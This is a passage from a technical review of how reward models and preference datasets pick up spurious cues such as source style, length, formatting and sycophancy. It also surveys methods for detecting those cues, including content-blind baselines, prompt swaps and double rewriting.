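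Users usually want an answer, so compliance is a reasonable cue most of the time, but it does harm when refusing was the right response. The three sycophancy features, by contrast, had little effect overall. Held-out reward models did worse when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question. They should have done better if they had been overusing that feature as a cue.

Verhoeven and colleagues also extracted features from the data to check that their own choice of features had not determined the result. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pair with a few features from a set, here of 32, and asked GPT-5 to describe each feature. In PRISM, the pairs that reward models ranked well with or without training had long, neutral chosen responses that complied fully, while the pairs with the highest CM had short chosen responses, sometimes a single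 word. The features separated the pairs in COMMUNITY much less clearly, probably because one model had written all the responses.

All these results come from small models. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the experiment on PRISM with a backbone of 3 billion parameters, using eight training runs and two held-out runs per pair. The estimates correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the same groups of features ranked highest, but this is only weak evidence about reward models with 10 billion parameters or more. The main experiment has only five held-out runs per pair, so the estimates for individual pairs are noisy. If the probability had a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the average of five runs would have a standard error of about 0.09. The regressions also find only associations. Showing that a cue causes a score would require changing the cue,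 or the reward model's internal representation of it, and measuring the result.

### The style of particular models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the scores of five existing reward models follow the writing style of particular language models. Four of the five are recent and score well on benchmarks: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant reward model built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model.

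They measured style by probability. If a language model $m$ finds a response more probable than other language models do, the response resembles $m$'s own writing. For each response they computed the log-probability per byte,

$$s_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)},$$

and subtracted the median of the same quantity over a panel of other models, which gives $\Delta s_m(x,y)$. The subtraction matters because every language model finds some responses more probable than others, simply because they use common phrases. They did this for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts. The dataset contains responses from 24 models. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, a correlation between ranks, of $\Delta s_m$ with each reward model's scores.

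The correlations between style and score rank were weak but statistically significant. Their average size across the ten language models, ignoring sign, ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 for the five reward models. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, so some styles raised the score and others lowered it. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of the variance in score ranks that a language model's style explains, which is about 1% on average and 4–16% for the models with the strongest effects. The 1% is the square of the average correlation, and averaging the squares would give a somewhat higher figure.

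A share of variance is hard to compare with the accuracies used so far. If a response's score and its closeness to a favoured model's style were both normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.1 between them would mean that the closer of two random responses gets the higher score about 53% of the time. A correlation of 0.4 would raise this to about 64%.

The measure is closely related to the log-ratio that a reward model learns from source-set labels. $\Delta s_m$ compares a response's probability under one model with its probability under a typical other model, per byte of text. A reward model that had learned only to tell $m$ from such a model would therefore have a rank correlation with $\Delta s_m$ close to 1 on responses of similar length. None of the five reward models has a correlation close to 1 for any of the ten language models. But the panel contains no models from OpenAI or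 Anthropic, because the calculation requires access to a model's probabilities. Fein and colleagues consider it plausible that reward models also respond to the styles of these companies' models, since both companies' models appear in common preference datasets.

They describe the scores as contaminated by style, but a correlation alone doesn't show that. Better models may write in similar ways, so part of the correlation may reflect quality. The calculation also pools responses to different prompts, so the correlation could arise only because some prompts attract both high scores and a certain style, which would be harmless. The result held when they changed the panel, the type of correlation and the way of adjusting for length.

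### A lean towards the base model

A reward model can favour one source before it is trained on any preference pairs, because it starts out as a language model with its own tendencies. This may explain the slight lean towards the base model's own family that *RewardBench 2* reports. The measurements by Fein and colleagues cannot confirm it directly, because the published averages leave out whether each correlation is positive or negative. They do show that two Skywork reward models of the same size, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen, were about equally sensitive to style overall (0.11 and 0.09).

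If a reward model's bias toward certain sources comes from its base model, balancing the sources in the preference data may not remove it. When the reward model judges responses, a slight bias would matter mainly for pairs that are close in quality.

*RewardBench 2* reports a separate finding about model families. When its developers used 17 reward models to train the same language model by reinforcement learning, results dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different lineage than the language model. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style could explain part of the drop. The experiment did not test this, and a difference in lineage affects more than style.

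### Intended and unintended features

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two OpenAssistant reward models. One had trained on three datasets, and the other on those three plus Anthropic's 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked every text for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the data was meant to teach. The other 17, which Revel and colleagues call "spoiler" features, included eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then regressed the reward scores on these features, with a separate baseline for each pair.

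Before training on Anthropic's data, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other features being equal. Afterwards, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. In this case, preference training strengthened an intended feature and weakened an unintended one. A cue in a finished reward model may therefore be left over from earlier training data, and measuring only the finished model cannot show this.

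The reward model's agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%, and Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance". Some of the labels in that 26% look doubtful, so the term may overstate how often the reward model is at fault. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model matched it, but on 34% of the pairs where neither did. The 74% is also in line with the 70–80% agreement that Djuhera and colleagues found for four open datasets. However, Revel and colleagues used the same model to label features and to compare responses, so its biases could affect both results.

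### Length and formatting

Researchers noticed early on that reward models prefer long answers. Verhoeven and colleagues cite Saito and colleagues (2023) and Singhal and colleagues (2024) on length, and Zhang and colleagues (2025) on formatting. In their own experiment on PRISM, the features for length and complexity together had an average effect of 0.36 on held-out pairs and 0.15 on training pairs. The reward models tended to rank a pair correctly without having seen it if the longer or more complex response won, but had to memorize the label if the shorter or simpler one did. The evidence from COMMUNITY is less clear, because more words helped while more sentences hurt.

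Newer reward models can be biased against longer answers. Fein and colleagues tested this with school maths problems. For each problem, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produce a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often. For all five reward models, the difference between the two rates was statistically significant. The older OpenAssistant model did no better than chance with the short correct answers but usually preferred the padded ones to the wrong answer. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

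The measured size of the length bias depends on which responses are compared. On the responses in *RewardBench 2*, the older model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with length. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.27, even though it belongs to the group that penalises padding. A model can penalise padding and still score longer responses higher, because padding adds only words, while longer responses in a benchmark may contain more useful content or answer prompts that attract higher scores. In another benchmark, the correlation among 64 responses to the same prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. This same-prompt correlation matters most for a developer who uses a reward model to choose between answers, but some methods that correct for length target a different measure.

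The new evidence on formatting is less direct. In COMMUNITY, the sparse autoencoder found a feature that GPT-5 described as structured bullet-point lists or templates. This feature was active in about half the pairs. One model wrote all those responses, so even responses from the same source often differ in format, and a reward model can learn to reward those differences.

### Why the source cue looks large in one study and small in another

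Model identity is the strongest determinant in PRISM, while in the five existing reward models an average language model's style explains about 1% of the variance in scores. The two analyses measure different things. The PRISM analysis covers all 21 chatbots at once and includes any differences in their quality. Fein and colleagues consider one language model at a time and subtract what the panel has in common, which probably also removes much of the quality difference. Their average also includes language models whose style had little effect. The 4–16% found for individual models is more relevant to a developer who takes most chosen responses from one model.

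The tests also differ in how closely they match the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues tested on held-out pairs from the same collection, so the responses came from the same 21 chatbots and a learned source cue was still useful. Fein and colleagues tested existing reward models on responses from ten models, in a collection that was not necessarily part of the reward models' training data. If the reward models had learned the habits of other models, the measurement could miss much of the effect.

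How developers build the pairs may also matter. The Allen Institute trained its reward model on about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, with responses from a wide pool of models, and about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. Its average sensitivity to style was the lowest of the five reward models, at 0.08. This is consistent with a large pool diluting the habits of any one model, but the highest value was only 0.12, and the reward models differ in other ways.

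Neither study examined a reward model trained only on pairs from one strong and one weak model, with labels set by source. The theory predicts the largest source cue in that case, because such data contain no conflict pairs. One could measure this directly by training a reward model on such pairs and testing it on same-source pairs that differ in correctness. Until someone does this, the weak correlations in existing reward models give little reason to assume that a model trained on such pairs would judge quality instead of source.

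## Testing the dataset: can the label be predicted without judging the response?

A developer can look for bad cues in the preference data before training a reward model, usually by giving a simple predictor too little information to judge the responses and seeing how many labels it still gets right. Training the reward model first and then studying its scores takes time, and it reveals a bad cue only after the model has learned it.

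### Hypothesis-only baselines

The best-known early tests of this kind come from natural language inference. A classifier for this task reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and, separately, Poliak and colleagues trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. Although the label is supposed to depend on both sentences, the Gururangan team's classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI, a standard dataset, about twice the accuracy of guessing among the three labels. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses, and they used some words mostly when writing contradictions.

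*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the test in four steps. The tester chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from both the training and test examples, trains a new model from scratch on what is left, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test set. High accuracy means that a model can predict the labels in a way the dataset's developers did not intend.

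Low accuracy from a classifier that sees only part of the input does not show that a dataset is free of artefacts, because an artefact may lie in a combination of the parts. To show this, Feng and colleagues altered SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, but the two together determine the label. A classifier that reads only one of the sentences does no better than chance, but one that reads both can label every example correctly from the code words, without understanding either sentence.

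The original SNLI has milder artefacts of the same kind. A stronger hypothesis-only classifier reached 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With that extra word, the classifier solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the whole premise. In one, the noun "camera" led it to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling.

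A high score from a partial-input baseline is a warning that a model trained on the full input might be ignoring part of it, but it doesn't prove that the model does. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger edited the context in datasets where such baselines score well, to create examples that a partial-input model must get wrong. Models trained on the full input got most of these examples right.

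With preference data, the tester could remove the prompt and train a reward model on the responses alone. The result would be hard to interpret, because a clear and complete answer often looks better than a garbled one even to someone who hasn't seen the question. A content-blind baseline removes the text of the responses as well. It receives only facts about each response, such as its length or which model wrote it, so it has to predict the label from correlations rather than by judging the responses.

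### The EmoPrefer audit

In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied content-blind baselines to EmoPrefer, a benchmark about emotions in video clips. For each pair of descriptions of a clip, a single annotator chose the more accurate one, and an automated judge has to predict that choice from the video, the sound and both descriptions. Seven models (the "generators") wrote the descriptions, and each pair comes from two different generators. Yang and colleagues dropped 471 ties, which left 1,625 pairs.

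They fine-tuned two judges with about 7 billion parameters each. One reads only the descriptions, and the other also receives video frames and sound. The main content-blind baseline is a logistic regression on 18 numbers that encode the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of their generators. A simpler predictor, the win-rate rule, calculates how often each generator's descriptions won in the training data and always picks the description from the generator with the higher rate.

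The table gives their scores as weighted F1, which here is close to accuracy in percent. Descriptions count as similar in length if their lengths differ by less than 15%. In conflict pairs, the annotator's choice went against the win-rate rule.

| Predictor | All pairs (1,625) | Similar length (310) | Conflict pairs (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
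| Length and generator | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Win-rate rule | 64.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Judge with text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Judge with text, video and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

The regression scored 65.8 and the audio-visual judge 66.8, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. Length contributed little, so restricting the test to descriptions of similar length barely changed the result, and a check for length alone would have missed the main cue.

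The judges never received the generators' names, so they can use the generator's identity as a cue only if the text reveals it. To test whether it does, one can train a simple source classifier to predict which generator wrote each response and compare its accuracy with chance. Yang and colleagues trained one on word frequencies, and it was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing among seven generators.

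The source must also help predict the label, and the win-rate rule tests whether it does. The generators' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and the rule matched the annotator's choice in 66% of pairs. The wordiest generator won only 63% of the time, so length doesn't explain the ranking.

A classifier can identify the source of responses accurately even when the style it detects hardly predicts preference labels. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a score that measures how much more probable a response is under a model fine-tuned on human writing than under the original chat model. The score identified the human-written response in nearly every test pair of one human and one model response, but it barely predicted the labels in three preference datasets. Among responses of similar length, its accuracy was at or below chance. These datasets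 compare model responses with each other or human responses with each other, so the result applies to human-like style, not to choices between a human response and a model response.

Yang and colleagues shuffled the generators' names to confirm what their regressions relied on, and the score of the generator-only regression fell from 65.5 to 47.3. Swapping the two names in a test pair reversed the combined regression's prediction in 45% of pairs, while swapping the lengths reversed it in 32%. We can learn little about the judges from these interventions, because the regressions had almost nothing else to rely on.

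On the conflict pairs, where the annotator and the win-rate rule chose different descriptions, most of the trained judges agreed with the rule in 63–80% of cases. A judge that wrote out its reasoning first did so in 59%, but its score across all pairs was also lower, at 59.7. An audio-visual judge that had never trained on these labels agreed with the rule in 64%. Yang and colleagues infer that this judge shares a stylistic preference with the annotators. The judge and the annotators could also agree because some generators really describe emotions better.

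They also trained a reward model on the text. Its score is the sum of three parts, for length, generator and content. A penalty keeps the content part from correlating with length or with the generator's win rate. They adapted this approach from a method called ODIN. Without the penalty, the reward model scored 61.3 on all pairs. With it, the content part alone scored 50.5, about the same as guessing.

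The labels may still contain more than style, because the penalty also removes any sign of quality that rises with the win rate, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Each version of the model also had only about 1,300 pairs to learn from. In the audio-visual version, the content part scored 46.2 on all pairs and 58.4 on the conflict pairs, so it had begun to rate the successful generators lower.

In the audit's firmest result, a judge that never saw the video did as well as one that saw it. Giving the audio-visual judge 16 frames instead of 12 didn't help. High agreement with the annotators on EmoPrefer therefore doesn't show that a judge has checked the descriptions against the video. As with PRISM, though, the results don't separate style from quality.

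An earlier version of the dataset has 574 pairs on which all three annotators agreed. It has only two generators, and a regression on either length or generator alone scores 79.7, so careful labelling did not remove the cue. Only one pair has descriptions of similar length, which makes it almost impossible to separate length from anything else.

### Why conflict pairs contain many wrong labels

A pair can be a conflict pair because the response from the less successful source really is better or because the annotator made a mistake, so selecting conflict pairs also selects for mistakes. Low scores on these pairs therefore may not be strong evidence that a judge relies on a cue, although Yang and colleagues interpret them as such.

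Suppose the better response comes from the favoured source in a share $t$ of pairs, and a share $e$ of labels is wrong regardless of the source. The label goes against the cue correctly in a share $(1-t)(1-e)$ of pairs and wrongly in a share $te$. The share of conflict pairs with a wrong label is then

$$\frac{te}{te + (1-t)(1-e)}.$$

With $t = 70\%$ and $e = 20\%$, 24% of all pairs are conflict pairs with a correct label and 14% are conflict pairs with a wrong one. About 37% of conflict pairs thus have the wrong label. A perfect judge, which always picks the better response, would score only 63% on them, compared with 90% on the remaining pairs. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

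| Favoured source is better | Wrong labels | Conflict pairs | Wrong labels among conflict pairs | Perfect judge on conflict pairs | Perfect judge on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 34% | 21% | 79% | 90% |
| 70% | 20% | 38% | 37% | 63% | 80% |
| 90% | 20% | 26% | 69% | 31% | 80% |
| 90% | 30% | 34% | 79% | 21% | 70% |

In EmoPrefer, 34% of the pairs are conflict pairs, which fits both the top and the bottom row. In the bottom row, a perfect judge would score 21% on conflict pairs and 70% overall, close to the text-only judge's 20.4% and 66.5%. So we can't tell from these scores alone whether a judge is recognising generators or is a good judge facing noisy labels. The text-only judge can hardly be perfect, since it never saw the video, but most audits of chat data have no such check.

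An error rate of 30% is high but not absurd for a single annotator choosing between descriptions of emotions. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites about 63% agreement between annotators on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At that level of agreement, if annotators err independently and equally often, each would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

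The calculation assumes that labelling mistakes are independent of the cue. If annotators pick the favoured source out of habit, the resulting mistakes agree with the cue, so the mislabelled pairs are not among the conflict pairs. The conflict pairs would then have fewer wrong labels than the formula gives.

A second, independent label solves much of the problem. The tester uses one annotator's label to select the conflict pairs and another's to score the judge. With $t = 70\%$ and $e = 20\%$, a perfect judge would agree with the second annotator on 80% of the selected pairs, as on any other pairs, while a judge that followed only the cue would agree on 42%. Only the conflict pairs need new labels, which would mean 552 pairs in EmoPrefer.

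### Truncated responses

Another test is to train a reward model on only the beginning of each response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in every pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens and trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on the shortened pairs. They compared these models with one trained on the full responses, using RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

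On a dataset of 80,000 pairs from Skywork, the full responses gave 75.85% accuracy. Keeping only the first 40% of each response gave 76.35%, and keeping the first 25% gave 69.92%. On a second dataset, cutting the responses in half raised accuracy from 65.96% to 72.16%. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the signal separating chosen from rejected responses is in their openings. They warn that a language model trained on such data may improve mainly in the first few tokens of its responses.

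The test shows where the signal is, but not whether it is quality, style or both. In the paper's example, the question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and each response answers in its first sentence, so the opening is enough to judge correctness. But an opening can also reveal which model wrote the response, for example through a stock phrase or a heading. Cutting both responses by the same percentage also preserves the ratio of their lengths, so a reward model could still score the longer one higher.

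Training a source classifier on the same openings would help to interpret the result. If the classifier can't predict the source, the reward model is unlikely to be using source information. RewardBench is a separate collection, so relying on a quirk of one training set probably wouldn't raise a reward model's score there much, though relying on a trait that many strong models share still could.

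### Searching for cues nobody has listed

Content-blind baselines and source classifiers test only cues that someone has thought of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks the code, and the system removes near-duplicates.

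The system then counts how often each pattern occurs with each label. It keeps patterns that have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many patterns at once, and pass again on held-out examples. (The odds ratio compares the odds of a label when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent, so 1 means no association.)

Ravuru and Srivastava ran this search separately on the six subsets of RewardBench 2. These are some of the patterns it found; the last column follows from the published odds ratios and percentages:

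| Subset | Pattern | Side | Share on that side with the pattern | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | about 42% |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Chosen | 89% | about 24% |
| Math | The phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 86% | about 21% |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 47% | about 24% |

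The Focus subset alone had 163 significant patterns. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. As Ravuru and Srivastava note, this could mean that the subset has no surface cues or that it has cues their patterns can't express. A line of code can count bullet points but can't easily detect a topic or tone. Feng and colleagues' warning about failed baselines applies here too.

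Ravuru and Srivastava call the patterns spurious, but their formal definition covers any attribute that changes the probability of a label, so correctness would count. They exclude real signs of quality only by asking GPT-4o for patterns irrelevant to the task, which doesn't always work. The strongest pattern in the Safety subset, with an odds ratio of 161, is refusing a prompt about personal information. Refusing is often the right answer to such a prompt, so the pattern partly reflects what the subset is meant to test. In film reviews, the same search found words such as "excellent" and "stupid", which predict the label because they express the opinion that the classifier has to detect.

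A predictive pattern may also have no effect on a trained model. A further stage of *UNMASK* edits a pattern out of the text and checks whether a classifier's prediction changes. In natural language inference, the pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, had no detectable effect on either of two classifiers, though that test had only 27 examples. Three other patterns affected one classifier but not the other. Ravuru and Srivastava had no target reward model for RewardBench 2, so their results there describe the benchmark, not any reward model's behavior on it.

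Sparse autoencoders can find features that are hard to write as code, as Verhoeven and colleagues did for PRISM. Movva and colleagues (2025) use them to describe preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies the method inside a reward model. It sorts features by whether their activity correlates positively or negatively with human preferences, and GPT-4o describes each one from the texts that activate it. One positive feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy, and another to structured, analytical content in maths and programming. The second could reflect sound reasoning or only its appearance, and GPT-4o's description can't show which.

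### Why shuffling the labels is a weak control

Researchers sometimes check a result by shuffling the labels at random and repeating the analysis. Galatolo and Beloucif did this in a study of how language models represent chosen and rejected responses. They recorded a model's internal activations for both sets and plotted them in two dimensions. The sets overlapped, but their centres were clearly apart, even in models without preference training. When they shuffled the labels, the centres coincided. They conclude that the separation reflects genuine preference structure.

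The control rules out an artefact of the plotting method, so the chosen and rejected responses do differ, but it doesn't show why. Shuffling breaks every connection between the labels and the text, including those with length and source. If the only difference were that the chosen responses were longer, the centres would still be apart with the real labels and coincide with the shuffled ones.

Galatolo and Beloucif also repeated the analysis with Llama 2, which came out four months before the preference dataset Nectar. A simple classifier on Llama 2's activations still predicted 78% of Nectar's labels. Llama 2 can't have memorised labels that didn't yet exist, but this check has the same limitation as the previous one, because the activations could still represent length or a source's style, which the classifier could use.

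Galatolo and Beloucif's own results suggest that length plays some part. Their classifiers were more accurate on Nectar (75–80%) than on the other two main datasets (58–63%), and in the Nectar pairs they misclassified, the chosen and rejected responses differed in length. Galatolo and Beloucif attribute this to the dataset and suggest training on pairs of similar length.

A more informative control shuffles the labels only among pairs that share the suspected cues. Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of their pairs. An ordinary shuffle reduces any classifier to about 50%, so a classifier that scores 70% on the real labels appears to have learned a preference. The tester can instead group the pairs by difference in length and shuffle which pairs A won within each group, so that A still wins 70% overall. A classifier that only recognises A still scores about 70% after this shuffle. If the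 classifier trained on the real labels does no better, there is no evidence that it has learned anything beyond source and length.

This control requires some variation in who wins. When the source sets the label, A wins every pair, so the shuffle changes nothing.

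## Testing the reward model by changing its inputs or its training data

A tester can check whether a trained reward model relies on a cue that predicts the labels by changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and seeing how the scores move. The test is useful only if the scores would move differently in a model that tracks quality than in one that tracks the source. For example, correcting typos proves little if the weak model makes more of them, because the score should rise in both cases.

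### Changing the prompt

The simplest change is to replace the prompt and keep both responses the same. If the new prompt made the other response the right one, a reward model that judged how well responses answer the prompt would reverse its ranking, while one that had only learned to recognise a source's style would rank them the same way whatever the prompt was.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a benchmark called Contrast Instructions on this idea. Each item has two similar prompts with different answers, such as questions about what RAM and ROM stand for. They drew the prompts from four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrase, and kept pairs that an embedding model rated as close but not equivalent. Their first measure, response consistency, is the share of items in which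 a prompt's own answer outscores the answer to the other prompt. The second, instruction consistency, measures how often an answer scores higher with its own prompt than with the other one. People had preferred both answers in their original settings, so a reward model gains little by favouring general qualities such as fluency.

Reward models built on LLaMA-7B and trained on the same four datasets reached 53.6% response consistency and 49.4% instruction consistency, where guessing gives 50%. Three of the paper's authors, voting on 100 items, reached 82.8% and 81.7%. The reward models are old and small, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The low scores also have a fairly benign explanation. Both responses in an ordinary preference pair address the same prompt, so training rarely rewards checking that a response fits the question. Instruction consistency is an even harder test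 because it compares scores across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss never does.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tried a cruder swap on a later reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets, replaced the prompts with others drawn at random from the same data, and recalculated the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. The gaps stayed centred near their original values. A quality such as fluency doesn't depend on the prompt, so a gap that survives the swap may reflect source style, real quality or both.

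To measure how much of a gap survives, Mao and colleagues split the reward into a prompt-related part $r_1$ and a prompt-free part $r_2$:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y).$$

Let $\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)$ be the difference between the scores of two responses to prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ is the number that solves

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_1,y_2)}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

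Subtracting the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ must leave each response with an even chance of being preferred, on average over the prompts that could have led to this pair. The left side of the equation falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a binary search finds the solution without training another model.

Averaging the raw gap over prompts would be simpler, but a few extreme scores can dominate the result. In an example adapted from the paper, $y_1$ scores a million points higher than $y_2$ on one prompt in a thousand and one point lower on all the others. The average gap is about 999 points in favour of $y_1$, although $y_2$ scores higher on 99.9% of prompts. The equation gives a prompt-free gap of about one point in favour of $y_2$.

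The equation weights each prompt by how likely it was to produce these two responses, but a long, specific answer usually fits only one prompt. If that prompt gets all the weight, the solution is $\Delta r_2 = \Delta r$, and the whole gap counts as prompt-free even if the reward depends heavily on the prompt. A large prompt-free gap is therefore convincing only for responses that could plausibly answer several prompts. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the additive form may not suit every reward model, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score in its own right.

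Deleting a prompt and altering it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a reward model uses the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that truncating the question barely changed reward models' scores or rankings of worked solutions, while shuffling the question or changing its numbers changed them a good deal. A worked solution often repeats the facts it needs, so a reward model may score it about the same without the question but differently when the question contradicts it. Testers should therefore alter the prompt so that the correct ranking reverses, as Contrast Instructions does.

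A reward model could pass that test and still add a bonus for bullet points to every relevant answer. Detecting the bonus would require changing the response.

### Rewriting a response, and rewriting it again

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. If only one version has bullet points, a reward model that tracks quality should score both about equally, unless the bullets make the answer easier to use. A reward model that learned to treat bullets as a sign of the strong source should score the bulleted version higher. Comparing existing responses with and without bullets can't replace this test, because those responses also differ in many other ways.

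Testers usually ask a language model to write the altered version of a response, and the model also makes changes they didn't ask for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when told to change only the sentiment of a text. The difference in score between the original and the rewrite then includes the effect of those corrections. This is especially a problem for studying source cues, because the rewriter is itself a source. A reward model that favours GPT-4o's phrasing might score every rewrite higher, whatever feature the tester asked GPT-4o to change.

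Their repair is to rewrite twice. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ be a rewrite of $y$ without the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ a rewrite with it. For a response that has the feature, the rewriter removes it and then puts it back, and the estimated effect is

$$r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

For a response that lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it and then takes it out. The test compares these two rewrites and leaves out the original, so the rewriter has corrected the typos in both texts.

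Reber and colleagues checked this on a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to start with a consonant, and still scored −5.6 when rewritten again to start with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would imply that the opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. As they increased the share of misspelt words, the estimates from single rewrites and from simple comparisons drifted further from zero, while those from double rewrites stayed close to it.

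Reber and colleagues prove that their rewriting method is unbiased under two assumptions. The incidental changes must be equally likely in both directions, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. Typos fit the first assumption because GPT-4o corrects them whichever way it is rewriting. Length may not fit it, because a rewriter tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one, so the two changes don't cancel. Reber and colleagues offer the theorem only as proof that the method can work, and the quality of a rewrite is still a matter of judgement.

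On several leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a plain comparison of existing responses, and larger estimates for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artifact of the plain comparison. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that a reward model's correlation with length depends heavily on the choice of responses.

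Double rewriting can isolate the effect of bullet points on the reward model's score, but not the effect of a source's style as a whole, because both final texts carry the rewriter's style. A possible alternative is to have the strong and the weak model each paraphrase the same set of answers. If people confirm that the paraphrases preserved the content, a consistent gap in reward scores between the two sets would come from style.

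### Comparing the scores with human choices

A counterfactual test shows that a feature raises the score, but not whether it should. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore collected human votes as well. They used double rewriting with GPT-4o to produce pairs of responses in which one version was longer, more list-like, fuller of jargon, more sycophantic or vaguer. They used 100 queries for each feature and collected three human judgements for each pair. On the same pairs, they tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on a Skywork preference dataset, and three commercial language models acting as judges.

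Their first measure, skew, is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins. The second, miscalibration, is the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. If $\Delta s_i$ is the score of the exaggerated version minus that of the base version, and $h_i$ is 1 when most people preferred the exaggerated version and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

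The reward models preferred the list-like version in 89.5% of pairs, compared with 60.1% for length. But they disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Both measures are necessary because the reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on roughly 40% of individual pairs. The commercial judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

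With 100 pairs, a disagreement rate of 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points, and a majority of three votes is also noisy. Agreement with people doesn't prove that a feature is a sign of quality, because the voters may just have liked the look of a list.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the features in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response had list formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. They argue that reward models amplify such imbalances, but the jump from 65.5% to a skew of 89.5% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The responses in a counterfactual pair are supposed to differ only in the feature being tested, so even a tiny bonus for lists decides every comparison, and a reward model that had learned the 65.5% rate exactly would have a skew of 100%. It would be more informative to compare the size of the bonus, measured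 as the difference in scores, with the correct size, which would be $\log(0.655/0.345)$, or about 0.64 points, if lists alone explained the imbalance.

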